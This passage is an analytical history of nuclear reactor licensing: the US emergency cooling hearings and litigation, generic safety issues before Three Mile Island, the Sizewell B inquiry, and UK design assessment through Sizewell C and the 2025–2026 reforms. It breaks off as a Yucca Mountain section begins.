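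McGowan noted that licensees had six months from January 1974 to show that they complied, with extensions for good cause. The AEC expected plants to lose about 5% of their power on average, and boiling-water reactors such as Pilgrim to lose somewhat less. Three of the four manufacturers had wanted the interim criteria weakened, and General Electric had opposed any tightening. Kendall called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic", arguing that without realistic experiments no set of numbers could show that the systems would work.

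### The attempt to shut twenty plants

The AEC kept licensing reactors throughout the hearing. In autumn 1972, with the hearing half finished, it told its licensing boards to set the cooling issue aside and proceed with seventeen new plants.

In 1973 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth went to court to stop twenty already licensed plants. General Electric and some nineteen utilities joined the suit (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The judge dismissed the case, partly because the campaigners had not gone to the AEC first. They then petitioned the AEC and appealed when it refused.

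Nader and Friends of the Earth argued that an older AEC rule required "abundant" emergency cooling and that the interim criteria did not ensure it, so a finding that a plant met the criteria did not show that it met the older rule. Robinson (1975) rejected this argument for the appeals court in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The judge wrote that the older rule stated a broad goal and the interim criteria spelled out what it meant in practice. Both served the legal standard of "reasonable assurance", which did not demand a guarantee and which the Supreme Court had accepted in the Fermi case.

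Robinson gave other reasons. Most witnesses at the national hearing, and the safety committee, had supported the interim criteria for temporary use. Neither Nader nor Friends of the Earth had taken part in that hearing, and he thought people who sit out a rulemaking should not be able to reopen it afterwards. Their lawyers, however, included Cherry, who knew the record better than almost anyone. Robinson also argued that if critical testimony obliged an agency to close plants, the agency could not consider stricter standards without calling its existing ones into question.

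That last point is a good one, since a regulator that must shut plants whenever it investigates will investigate less. But together with the Pilgrim ruling, it meant that the cooling dispute could not stop a plant while the AEC was still hearing it. Licensing boards had to leave the question to the national hearing, and the courts let the AEC finish. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the hearing mainly to get a troublesome question out of the licensing cases. The hearing certainly had that effect, but the motive is harder to establish, because environmentalists as well as industry had asked for a single proceeding.

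### Whether the hearing improved the rule

Perhaps the AEC would have reached similar limits through its own research, without more than 120 days of hearings. Its staff based both the 2,200°F limit and the oxidation limit on laboratory experiments with brittle zirconium, and the AEC had stated in the interim criteria that further experiments might lead it to revise the temperature. Staff also found problems without help from opponents. According to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter, they discovered in 1972, while reviewing other plants, that fuel pellets could become denser in use, which might affect safety.

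The AEC's conduct before the hearing makes this doubtful. Walker reports that annual spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, as the AEC gave priority to breeder reactors. In June 1971 it stopped paying for the Oak Ridge fuel-rod experiments, soon after they began to produce awkward results. Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director, complained to the AEC's chairman in February 1972 that Oak Ridge should have been as involved in writing the interim criteria as it had since been in preparing testimony. The AEC already employed or funded most of the people with relevant doubts, but it seems to have consulted some of them properly only once it had to defend the criteria in public. The most likely explanation is that the better limits came from the research, which the AEC took seriously because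 of the hearing.

The hearings also changed what the AEC studied. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, who resigned within weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later described the hearings as a main reason loss of coolant received the most attention in its research, although it was only one of about 47 events that safety reports analysed. Concentrating on one accident left less attention for the others, and many other problems common to many plants never had a similar hearing.

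In December 1978, researchers ran a large loss-of-coolant test on a scaled-down nuclear reactor in Idaho. According to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, this and later tests showed that the calculation methods required since 1973 were conservative. UCS's 1971 warning that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" now looks too pessimistic for this kind of accident. But its main complaint had been that the AEC was licensing plants without the experiments to support its confidence, and Pilgrim got its licence six years before those results.

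## Three Mile Island and the safety issues set aside as generic

By the mid-1970s a safety question could drop out of a reactor's licensing case unanswered if it was generic, meaning common to many plants. Emergency cooling had gone to a national hearing, but the NRC gave most other generic issues to its own engineers and continued licensing reactors in the meantime. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, and about half the core melted. The presidential inquiry that followed criticised the NRC's handling of generic issues, although the agency had never put the problem behind the accident on its shortlist of serious ones.

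### How a problem became generic

*Requests for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues* (Schwencer, 1981), a letter from the NRC to a utility, describes the procedure in an enclosure. When the staff learned of a new problem from an operating plant, a research result or a design review, they first asked whether it needed immediate action. Sometimes it did, as in 1975, when the agency made some boiling-water reactors run at reduced power because parts around the fuel were wearing out. In most cases the staff decided that existing plants could keep running and new ones could be licensed, and the problem went into a programme of longer study.

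Every issue in the programme had therefore passed a kind of safety test, but the staff applied it themselves and did not have to hear from anyone outside. The programme listed 133 issues in January 1978, according to the NRC.

One of the safety issues set aside as generic was the possibility that a reactor would fail to shut itself down. When a plant has a routine upset, such as the loss of a pump, the control rods are supposed to drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Engineers had worried since 1969 about what would happen if the rods did not drop. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which kept its own list of generic items, counted this one as resolved in an "administrative" sense, meaning that the technical evaluation and the changes to plants were still to come.

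### What a licensing board could look at

At the construction permit stage, a licensing board had to check that the application and the staff's review were adequate, even if nobody objected, but it did not repeat the review. At the operating license stage, it decided only the issues the parties disputed. It could raise another serious safety matter itself, but until late 1979 the rules allowed this only in extraordinary circumstances. If no intervenor raised a generic issue, the board could rely on the staff's judgment of it at both stages.

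The early stage was also a poor time to settle a generic safety issue. As in the Fermi case, the answer might emerge only during construction. In an NRC transcript, a speaker named Shields points out that some generic issues would not affect a reactor until it had been running for a while.

On 23 November 1977 an NRC appeal board ruled on how far the staff could go in setting safety issues aside as generic. Gulf States Utilities wanted to build two reactors at River Bend in Louisiana, and the state had tried to raise issues from the lists of generic problems. The board held that an objector who cited a listed issue also had to show that it mattered for the safety of the particular reactor, and that the application ignored it or dealt with it badly.

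The board also required the staff to explain in their Safety Evaluation Report how each significant open issue affected the plant, so that the licensing board and the public would not have to search through other documents. As Schwencer quotes the decision, the staff might show that the problem was already solved for this reactor, or that there was good reason to expect a solution before the reactor started. They might also show that the problem would not matter for several years and that other measures could keep the plant safe if it was still unsolved by then. The appeal board extended the requirement to operating licences in 1978, in a case about the North Anna plant in Virginia.

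The River Bend decision improved disclosure and gave would-be intervenors a written explanation to challenge. But it did not forbid the NRC to license a plant with a generic safety issue unresolved, and it set no deadline for resolving one.

Three weeks later, in a law of 13 December 1977, Congress told the NRC to produce a plan for "unresolved safety issues" by 1 January and to report on progress every year. The conferees who wrote the final text wanted timetables, cost estimates and the reasons for the NRC's priorities. The agency sent its existing list of 133 issues, then spent 1978 deciding which ones Congress had meant. It settled on 17 and published them in January 1979.

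To count as an unresolved safety issue, a problem had to affect several plants, raise important questions about whether existing requirements were adequate, and involve conditions "not likely to be acceptable over the lifetime of the plants it affects". The NRC was thus licensing plants with faults that it expected would need fixing.

In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may not normally impose more procedure on an agency than the law requires, although the agency may choose to offer more. An environmental group had objected to the operating licence of a plant in Vermont because of the waste it would produce. The AEC dealt with waste in a separate rulemaking without cross-examination, and an appeals court overturned the rule because it found the procedure inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed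 that decision.

The Court decided a second case with it, in which opponents of a plant at Midland, Michigan, complained that the AEC had not properly considered energy conservation as an alternative to the reactors. The Court replied that objectors must explain their position clearly enough for the agency to respond. They could not make "cryptic and obscure reference" to a subject and later ask a court to cancel the decision because the agency had neglected that subject.

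The Midland case also involved generic issues. The safety committee's letter on the plant had mentioned "other problems" with large water reactors and referred readers to its earlier reports. The appeals court thought the committee should explain these problems in terms the public could understand. The Supreme Court disagreed because the committee's main job was to give technical advice, and informing the public came second.

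It is reasonable to ask objectors to be specific, but outsiders often needed an explanation of a generic issue before they could write a specific objection, because the NRC staff and the manufacturers had most of the details. River Bend provided for such an explanation, but only as the NRC's own rule, which the agency could change.

### A stuck valve in Ohio

The accident at Three Mile Island had a close precursor. On 24 September 1977, two months before the River Bend decision, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new reactor near Toledo, Ohio. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had also supplied the second reactor at Three Mile Island, which was then nearly ready to run.

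The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. With the valve open, the pressure fell and water elsewhere began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing coolant. Emergency cooling had started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they thought the system was too full. After about twenty minutes they realised what had happened and closed a second valve, the block valve, behind the first. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage.

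Several people understood how serious this could have been. On 1 November 1977 Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had looked into the event, suggested that the company tell its customers when it was safe to turn emergency cooling off. On 10 January 1978 the NRC's Thomas Novak signed an internal memo warning that a misleading pressuriser level could lead operators to stop the cooling too early. The NRC did not send the warning to any plant. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had identified the same danger through calculations and sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis in 1978.

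The NRC licensed the second Three Mile Island reactor on 8 February 1978. The next day Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues that the Davis-Besse event, had it happened at full power, would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed clear instructions for operators. Others at the company wondered whether following them might overfill the system, and thirteen months later the company had still not sent them. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had been pursuing the Davis-Besse event, finally took his concerns to two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

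Six days later, at 4 a.m., the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The relief valve opened, as it should have, and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators saw the pressuriser filling and cut back the emergency cooling. This reactor had been running at 97% of full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

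### The Kemeny Commission

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission published its report, *The Need for Change*, in October 1979. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it also found that their training and instruments had left them badly prepared, and that nobody had passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers.

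The NRC's review had also missed the relief valve. The review closely examined equipment classed as "safety-related", but the relief valve was left out of that class because the block valve behind it could do its job, and the block valve was left out because it had the relief valve in front of it.

The commission accepted that a plant could get a licence before an industry-wide problem was solved, provided that the NRC had a strict procedure for solving it on time, but it found no such procedure. It wrote that calling an issue generic could be "a convenient way of postponing decision on a difficult question", and gave the failure of control rods to drop as an example of a long-delayed issue.

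The commission's recommendations on licensing drew on both approaches, settling safety questions before public review and disputing them in it. It wanted the NRC to settle safety issues before a builder had committed large sums, to hold a single hearing on construction and operation when the design was complete enough, and to resolve recurring issues by rulemaking. It also recommended setting a deadline for any issue left open in a licensing case and letting boards pursue any safety issue, whether or not a party had raised it. Finally, it proposed a new office that would take part in hearings and press for answers but stay out of the private negotiations between staff and applicants, so that it would have no earlier agreement to defend.

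### Whether either model would have caught the valve

The Davis-Besse incident happened four and a half months before the NRC licensed the Three Mile Island reactor, so there was time to act on it. Under strict prior resolution, the NRC would have held the licence until the operators had correct instructions. The fix was cheap and needed no research. But prior resolution covers only questions that someone has recognised as applying to the plant under review. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC's staff knew about the stuck valve, but the applicant, Metropolitan Edison, did not know enough to raise it. Neither a stuck relief valve nor a misleading water level appears among the 17 issues on the January 1979 shortlist. The nearest is probably the very broad heading "systems interaction".

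Local groups intervened in the operating licence hearing and questioned, among other things, whether the plant could survive the crash of a large aircraft from the nearby Harrisburg airport. The question was sensible, and an appeal on it was still open when the accident happened, but the groups had no way of knowing about the valve. With Novak's memo, they might have written a contention specific enough to satisfy River Bend. Cherry and Ford had shown in the emergency cooling hearings how much opponents could do with an internal memo, but the opponents there already knew what the dispute was about and had national backing. It seems unlikely that a small local group would have asked for the right document among thousands.

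Opponents in the Pilgrim case had come close to raising a related danger, but the board let them discuss hydrogen only on the assumption that emergency cooling worked. At Three Mile Island the operators turned the cooling down, and far more than 1% of the zirconium reacted with steam. The resulting hydrogen burned inside the containment building that afternoon, but the building held. In this case the limits on the hearing did keep out a question that turned out to matter, although the operators at Three Mile Island would not have learned from an argument at Pilgrim to leave the pumps running.

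The more basic difficulty is that both models concentrate on the period before approval, but this warning came from a plant already running. The operators needed a letter from Babcock & Wilcox or the NRC.

### The NRC's defence

A regulator that had to answer every research question before licensing a plant could never license one, because new questions keep arising from operating plants. Water hammer, a violent pressure pulse in a pipe, shows why the staff were reluctant to wait. Schwencer reports more than 200 incidents since 1971. Most of the damage was minor, such as bent pipe supports, and none of the incidents released radioactive material. Much of what the staff knew about water hammer came from the plants where it had occurred. A ban on new licences would also have left every existing plant running with the same problem.

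For the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the staff examined eight of the original issues that were still open and four newer ones. They concluded that the plant could run safely without waiting for the NRC to finally resolve eleven of the issues. They withheld a conclusion on the twelfth, the forces on a pool of water when relief valves discharge into it, until they had finished reviewing it.

This is a good answer to a demand for complete knowledge, but the Kemeny Commission had instead complained about issues left open without a deadline. Such an issue could stay unresolved while the NRC licensed more plants with the same fault, and each new plant made the eventual repair more expensive for the industry. Justice Douglas had described this financial pressure for a single reactor in the Fermi case.

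### After the accident

The NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. It required plants to fit instruments showing whether a relief valve was actually open, and to train their operators better. It also created an office to study reports from operating plants and put Michelson in charge. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to share such reports. These changes most directly addressed the failure after Davis-Besse.

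The changes to licensing were smaller. In November 1979 the NRC dropped the words "extraordinary circumstances" from the rule on issues that boards raise themselves, but in 1981 it told boards to notify the commissioners whenever they used the power. It never created the independent hearing office. It did appoint a programme director for unresolved safety issues. According to a deposition in the NRC's files, this was Stephen Hanauer, the former chairman of the emergency cooling task force. In 1981 the commissioners added four issues to the list, including hydrogen. That November, four years after the River Bend decision, the staff wrote to the plant's owner to ask what it was doing in the meantime about each of twelve open issues, and what it would do if the research failed.

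Progress was uneven. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. The NRC adopted a rule on such failures in 1984, fifteen years after engineers had raised the problem. No such failure had caused an accident in the meantime, which partly supports the staff's view that plants could run while they studied the problem, but Salem suggests that luck played a part. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, charged that the pattern had continued into the 1990s, with plants rarely making the necessary changes promptly even after the NRC had declared an issue resolved. Because it is a campaigning document, it is better evidence that delays persisted than of why they did.

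The NRC eventually adopted a form of prior resolution for new designs. Under the Part 52 rules of 1989, a company seeking certification had to propose technical answers to all unresolved safety issues and all medium- and high-priority generic issues relevant to its design. This requirement covered issues that were on the NRC's list six months before the company applied. The agency certified two designs under these rules in 1997, which shows that a regulator can require answers to a dated list of serious questions and still approve reactors. This rule would also miss a problem like the Davis-Besse valve unless someone had already put it on the list.

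## Sizewell B: a public inquiry that opened before the safety review was finished

In January 1981 the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state body that ran the power stations of England and Wales, applied to build the Sizewell B reactor on the Suffolk coast. It was to be a pressurised water reactor, the type used at Three Mile Island. Britain had used such reactors only for military purposes. The CEGB needed two approvals, one after a public inquiry and one after a safety review by government engineers, and ministers had to decide which process should come first.

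The public inquiry led to the energy secretary's consent, which also brought planning permission. According to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*, the county and district councils objected to the plant, and the minister appointed a barrister, Sir Frank Layfield, as inspector. An inspector hears the applicant and the objectors and advises the minister, who is free to disagree. Unlike a US licensing board, Layfield could not refuse permission himself. The safety review led to a site licence from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), whose engineers examined the applicant's safety case without holding a hearing. The NII could withhold the licence whatever the minister decided.

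Layfield's inquiry nevertheless covered safety. The minister's list of relevant matters included the reactor's design, construction and operation, and "in particular the views of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate". Layfield therefore had to take account of views that the NII was still forming.

### The order of the two reviews

Ministers at first leaned towards settling safety questions before the inquiry. In a parliamentary exchange recorded in Hansard's *Pressurised water reactors*, the MP Mark Lennox-Boyd suggested that the inquiry could not begin until the NII had given the reactor qualified approval. He also feared that the NII would lose authority if an inquiry could then overrule it. The minister, Norman Lamont, answered that "in a sense" this was right. A parliamentary committee wanted the NII to go further and grant the licence before the inquiry. Stanley Orme, Labour's energy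 spokesman, later told the Commons that the government had accepted this recommendation (Hansard, 1987).

By July 1981 the government was promising much less. In a written answer, the energy secretary, David Howell, said that the NII would publish an account of its "assessment to date" before the inquiry (Hansard, 1981). He explained that the NII's work was continuous, with separate decisions on starting construction, loading fuel and running at power. This is true of any reactor, but it does not explain why the NII could not have finished the part of its assessment needed for the construction decision before the inquiry.

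Howell's successor, Nigel Lawson, set the timetable in January 1982. The CEGB would publish its pre-construction safety report in April, the NII would report on safety issues by the end of June, and the inquiry would open the following January, which gave objectors about six months to study both reports. Tony Benn, a former energy secretary, asked Lawson to release everything the department held, including serious doubts about the design that Benn had seen in office. Lawson replied that the inquiry would have more documentation than ever before (Hansard, 1982), but he did not promise to release the department's own papers.

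The inquiry opened on 11 January 1983 and closed on 7 March 1985, before the NII had finished its safety assessment. In January 1987 a minister told Parliament, according to Hansard, that the assessment needed another two to three months. Eddie Ryder, the chief inspector, blamed a staff shortage. He told the parliamentary committee that the NII put operating plants first, and that for new ones it could either lower its standards or take longer. It had chosen to take longer, which was the right choice for safety, but objectors spent two years disputing a design before the NII had reached a final view of it.

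### Two years of evidence

The inquiry sat for 340 days, mainly at Snape Maltings, a few miles from the site. Ridout, writing in a construction magazine, reports that the evidence included more than 4,000 letters from objectors. Layfield, helped by expert assessors, wrote a report of over 3,000 pages, which the government published on 26 January 1987.

Estimates of the inquiry's cost depend on whose spending they include. A minister put the official share at about £2.9 million by October 1985 (Hansard, 1985). Another minister gave a figure of £2.5 million, but said the full cost would be several times higher with spending by the CEGB and the other parties included (Hansard, 2002). O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988), in *Sizewell B*, a study based on five years of research, put the minimum at £25 million. They thought nobody would ever know how much the inquiry had saved by making the reactor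 safer or cheaper.

The inquiry also took so long that its evidence was old by the time Layfield reported. The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded in April 1986, a year after the last hearing, and Layfield's report did not cover it. Orme argued that the government should have recalled the inquiry. Howell, by then a backbencher, replied that Chernobyl's design was entirely different and that Western countries had rejected it decades earlier. His reply did not address Orme's other concern, human error. Layfield had written that no reliable method yet existed for quantifying the effect of human error on safety.

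### Money for the objectors

At a preliminary meeting in June 1982, the barrister for Friends of the Earth asked for public funds for the objectors, comparing them to David and the CEGB to Goliath. Hansard (1982) reports that Layfield sent the minister a letter setting out their arguments. Lawson refused, as he had signalled in January, when he told the Commons that he knew of no precedent. Another MP, Norman Atkinson, told him later in the same exchange that there were some. Hansard's *Pressurised water reactor Sizewell* reports that the electricity workers' unions also strongly opposed funding.

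Keith Stainton, a Conservative MP whose constituency adjoined the site, suggested that the CEGB could pay through independent trustees. He said that unless this inquiry settled the argument with some certainty, opponents would raise it again at every later reactor of the same type. Lawson left the matter to the CEGB.

The economist Kay, in *Meeting of closed minds*, calls the gap in knowledge between the sides "glaring", but he has little sympathy for the objectors. He thinks their main groups had nothing useful to contribute to an analysis of the business case. Even if he is right, that isn't a reason to deny them funding, because they wanted the money partly to hire people who could contribute.

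Layfield got help for himself instead. Lawson agreed to appoint Henry Brooke as counsel to the inquiry, and Layfield brought in the Cambridge Energy Research Group for an independent view of the costs. He found that the CEGB had significantly overestimated future coal and oil prices, and on coal he generally accepted the National Coal Board's forecasts. But the Coal Board was another large state body with its own forecasters. Independent experts can help an inspector check an applicant's calculations, but they pursue the inspector's questions, and a residents' group may have different ones.

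### The pressure vessel

The core of a pressurised water reactor sits inside a thick steel vessel. The emergency cooling systems that Americans had argued about in 1972 and 1973 were designed to cope with a broken pipe. If the vessel itself split open, water might drain out as fast as the pumps supplied it, so the CEGB had to show that the vessel would not fail.

Before the inquiry, a study group under Walter Marshall examined how cracks and other defects in the metal might cause the vessel to fail. The government said it would give the inquiry the group's report and the CEGB's safety report, except for a small amount of commercially confidential material (Hansard, 1982). Marshall also chaired the task force coordinating the CEGB's safety report, so he was not a detached reviewer. When an MP asked in May 1982 how much the group's findings would add to the price of the vessel, the minister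 replied that the inquiry would be an opportunity to address such questions (Hansard).

At the inquiry, the CEGB relied partly on ultrasonic inspection, in which an operator sends high-frequency sound into the steel and looks for echoes from hidden cracks. The evidence showed that the technique could in principle find dangerous defects. It did not yet show that the procedures and operators at Sizewell would find them, so the CEGB still had to validate both. The public inquiry had made clear what further evidence was needed, but the NII would have to judge the results after the inquiry closed.

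In 1991 Ken Livingstone, then an MP, asked what assessment anyone had made of the risk that an external crack would make the vessel explode. The minister referred him to the inquiry reports and the NII's examination of the safety cases, according to Hansard (1991). Sizewell B started up in 1995. After inspectors found flaws called hydrogen flakes in the vessels of two Belgian reactors, the plant's owner examined the Sizewell vessel during a shutdown. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the British regulator was satisfied that it had no such flaking. This is good evidence that the vessel lacks one kind of defect, but it doesn't show that the inquiry improved the vessel, because the CEGB might have validated its inspections without the inquiry.

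### Layfield's advice

Layfield recommended that the minister give consent, provided that the expected economic benefit justified the risk and that the risk was confidently expected to be tolerable. He wrote that the level of tolerable risk should reflect the public's views as far as practicable.

On the day the report was published, the Labour MP Kevin Barron read parts of chapter 108 to the Commons. In it, Layfield acknowledged that the examination of safety "was not exhausted" and that the design was incomplete and "not yet susceptible of a final assessment of its safety". Barron asked whether the NII and the CEGB would now make the final safety decision between themselves, since both seemed to work in "a cloud of secrecy". According to Hansard (1987), the minister replied that Barron could not have read the whole report in an hour and 45 minutes.

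For example, the inquiry took evidence on the systems that would shut down and control the reactor after a fault, but a minister confirmed in Hansard in February 1987 that nobody had submitted the detailed computer programs.

Layfield left several open questions for others to answer later. He asked the NII to satisfy itself that the plant would be safe if its two generators fell out of step with each other and with the national grid. He wanted a training simulator ready for operators at least a year before fuel loading, and he asked the defence secretary to look for ways to reduce illegal military flights near the site. He also recommended that the CEGB publish its final pre-construction safety report and final safety review as soon as they were available. Objectors could then read the answers to questions the inquiry had left open, but they would no longer have an inspector to hear their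 criticisms.

### Consent in March 1987

Peter Walker, the energy secretary, gave his consent to Sizewell B on 12 March 1987. He told Parliament that the NII saw "no safety obstacles of substance" to a licence. According to Hansard, the NII and the CEGB were still finalising the safety report at the end of April. Orme had claimed in February that the NII had not received a safety report. He presumably meant the final version, since the CEGB had planned to publish a safety report in 1982.

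The minister could argue that his consent did not settle the safety question, because the CEGB could not build without the licence. Layfield had no power over the licence, which the NII issued later that year, but his inquiry influenced it. According to Hansard, the NII carried out two of his recommendations by attaching conditions to the licence, and its parent body, the Health and Safety Executive, planned a discussion paper on tolerable risk.

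Walker accepted the recommendation on publication "in principle", subject to commercial sensitivity. By October 1988 the safety report was in the parliamentary libraries and open to the public at several CEGB premises, but the CEGB had removed confidential material from the supporting documents, according to Hansard (1988). The NII had the complete versions.

The CEGB proposed to use the Sizewell B safety report, with minor changes, for a similar reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and the report went before the inspector at the Hinkley Point inquiry. Objectors could therefore finally respond to the finished report at a public inquiry, though one about a different power station.

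### Assessing the design before the site

In 2007 British regulators began using generic design assessment (GDA) to examine reactor designs separately from proposals to build them at particular sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which replaced the NII, examines safety and security, while the Environment Agency and its Welsh counterpart examine waste and pollution. GDA resembles American design certification, but ONR's *New reactors* describes it as voluntary, and a company that completes it still needs a site licence.

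Under the guidance in force before the 2026 reforms, a full assessment had three steps. First, the company and the regulators agreed on the assessment's scope and timetable. Second, in the fundamental assessment, the regulators looked for basic problems that might make the design unacceptable in Britain. Third, they examined the detailed evidence. If they were satisfied, ONR issued a design acceptance confirmation and the environmental regulators issued a matching statement.

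The regulators could also accept a design provisionally and publish a numbered list of "GDA issues", as they did in 2011 for the French EPR and the American AP1000. The designer had to close every issue before the design could receive full acceptance. This avoided the fault that the Kemeny Commission had found in the NRC's treatment of generic issues, because a design could not gain full approval while a problem on the list remained open.

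Each company in GDA must run a website where the public can read about the design and comment on it. The American company Holtec did this for its SMR-300, a small reactor whose fundamental assessment ran from August 2024 to March 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300 fundamental assessment* (2026). People can comment while the design is still fairly easy to change, which Sizewell's objectors could not do with the final safety report. But GDA has no hearing where outsiders can question the designer's engineers. The company also edits what the public sees. UK HPR1000's *Pre-Construction Safety Report (PCSR) V2*, published for a Chinese design, states that the company decided for itself what to remove, in line with the regulators' guidance.

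GDA does not freeze a design either. According to ONR, the EPR's designers proposed 82 changes during its assessment and before the first site licence. Changes continued at Hinkley Point C, the first British plant to use the design. In one later phase, the builder put only 7% of the modifications in its most significant category, some of them because of their cost or effect on the schedule rather than for nuclear safety.

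### Sizewell C

Sizewell C, a pair of EPRs next to Sizewell B, should have been an easy case because regulators had already assessed the design and it was being built at Hinkley Point C. The developer applied for planning consent in May 2020 and for a site licence that June.

By law, the planning inspectors had six months to examine the plans for Sizewell C. Walberswick Parish Council's *Planning Inspectorate completes its work on Sizewell C* counts about a week of open hearings, 15 hearings on specific issues and a record 4,204 documents. The last of the issue hearings dealt with the site's lack of a drinking water source. Layfield's inquiry into Sizewell B had sat for 340 days. The time limit spares everyone an inquiry of that length, but it also leaves objectors much less time to test the evidence.

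The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) withheld Sizewell C's licence in July 2022. ONR's *Sizewell C Licensing* (2022) found that the application met almost all the requirements, but the company did not yet have secure rights to the land. A shareholder agreement also gave its parent company control of important safety and security policies, which ONR wanted the licence holder to control. The government could still give planning consent later that month because the law does not connect the two decisions, although ONR would not let nuclear construction start without that consent.

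ONR granted Sizewell C's licence in 2024, after a further assessment. A modern licence allows less than Sizewell B's did. In the 1980s the CEGB needed a licence before it could start building, whereas Sizewell C's owner also needs ONR's separate permission before it starts the first construction that affects nuclear safety. In 2022 ONR said the company would have to do "substantial further analysis" in some technical areas to get that permission.

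Some of this analysis concerned the turbines. A turbine that spins too fast can break apart and throw out heavy metal fragments, and Sizewell B is next door. In one assessment, ONR judged that the company could work on this risk after licensing, because the risk was acceptable for that stage and the company could still choose between designs. ONR linked the issue to a hold point, a stage of construction that the company could not begin without permission. Another ONR assessment listed what was missing, including the design of the physical protection and the evidence for how often a turbine might run out of control.

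A hold point early in construction reduces the financial pressure that Justice Douglas described in the Fermi case, because most of the money has not yet been spent. But outsiders still have no hearing at which to dispute the company's answer.

Separate reviews can also leave a question without a public examination. Together Against Sizewell C (TASC), a local campaign group, has brought a legal challenge over extra flood barriers that Sizewell C may need later. It says that the planning inspectors never assessed the barriers, and that the company cannot raise the platform under the reactors once the station is built. TASC argues that the inspectors might have considered a higher platform if they had known about the barriers. Its point about timing is sound, because if a safety review calls for barriers after construction, it is too late to choose a higher platform. However, TASC was raising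 money for its case when it wrote this, so it had a reason to present the omission as serious. The group also notes that ministers approved the plant against the advice of all five planning inspectors. Another group, Stop Sizewell C, was still objecting in June 2026 that the coastal site was vulnerable to climate change (*Sizewell C the Unanswered Questions*, 2026).

### The 2025 Taskforce

The government had meanwhile decided the system was too slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. According to The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform*, the taskforce proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation that would act as a single decision-maker across the regulators, planners and other approval bodies. It also wanted clearer rules on how much risk is tolerable, a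 question Layfield had raised almost forty years earlier.

A single commission could consider the flood barriers and the platform together. It would also mean that planning inspectors and nuclear engineers no longer reached their conclusions independently, so objectors who failed to persuade the commission would have fewer other bodies to turn to. Much would depend on whether the commission held public hearings on safety.

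In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but with qualifications, as Minhinick notes in a law firm's commentary, *Building our nuclear nation*. The government promises in *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. In May the regulators published a new framework for assessing designs and a policy on using the judgements of foreign regulators. ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* gives a target of two years for an assessment. UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027* says assessments previously took three to four years, and reports that a think tank found the government had carried out only 10 of the 47 recommendations by September.

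## Yucca Mountain: documents disclosed before the application, disputes heard after it

The NRC planned a different order from the one at Sizewell for the proposed US nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Its staff would first go through the open technical questions with the applicant. The applicant would then have to publish its documents, including the unfavourable ones, before the NRC could accept its application and let opponents dispute it in a hearing. The NRC chose which objections to hear, but its judges never heard the evidence on them.

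The repository would hold spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste in tunnels about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 1987 Congress barred the Department of Energy (DOE) from considering any other site, and in 2002 it overrode Nevada's veto. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on the radiation people could receive. DOE had to apply to another federal agency, the NRC, for permission to build, and the NRC had three years from the application to decide.

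### What the staff agreed with the applicant

The NRC's staff grouped their questions into nine "key technical issues", among them volcanoes, earthquakes, groundwater and the lifetime of the waste containers. According to *U.S. DOE Approach to Address U.S. NRC Key Technical Issues*, the NRC and DOE met between August 2000 and September 2001 and reached 293 agreements. In each one DOE promised to supply more information, such as the data behind its assessment of earthquake risk. The agencies had not agreed that the repository was safe, and the Las Vegas Sun described the agreements more accurately in August 2002 when it called them "gaps".

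The NRC's *List and Status of Key Technical Issues for High-Level Waste Disposal* marks all nine issues "closed-pending". The staff used this label when they thought DOE's approach and the information it had promised would probably be enough for an initial application. The NRC calls the label "merely a bookkeeping term". Its chairman had to explain this in a January 2001 letter because readers could easily infer more progress than the agencies had made. Even when the staff closed an issue completely, they meant only that DOE had gathered enough information for an application to be worth reviewing.

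None of this bound the licensing boards, which would decide disputes at the hearing. The staff would be one party there, so its agreements with DOE could not remove Nevada's right to object. DOE accepted that any party could raise a "resolved" issue again. The agreements therefore had none of the finality of a Part 52 design certificate. That seems right, since the staff had often accepted a promise of evidence it had not yet seen. The agreements were still useful to DOE, which learned early what the NRC would expect to find in the application.

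### Publishing the documents first

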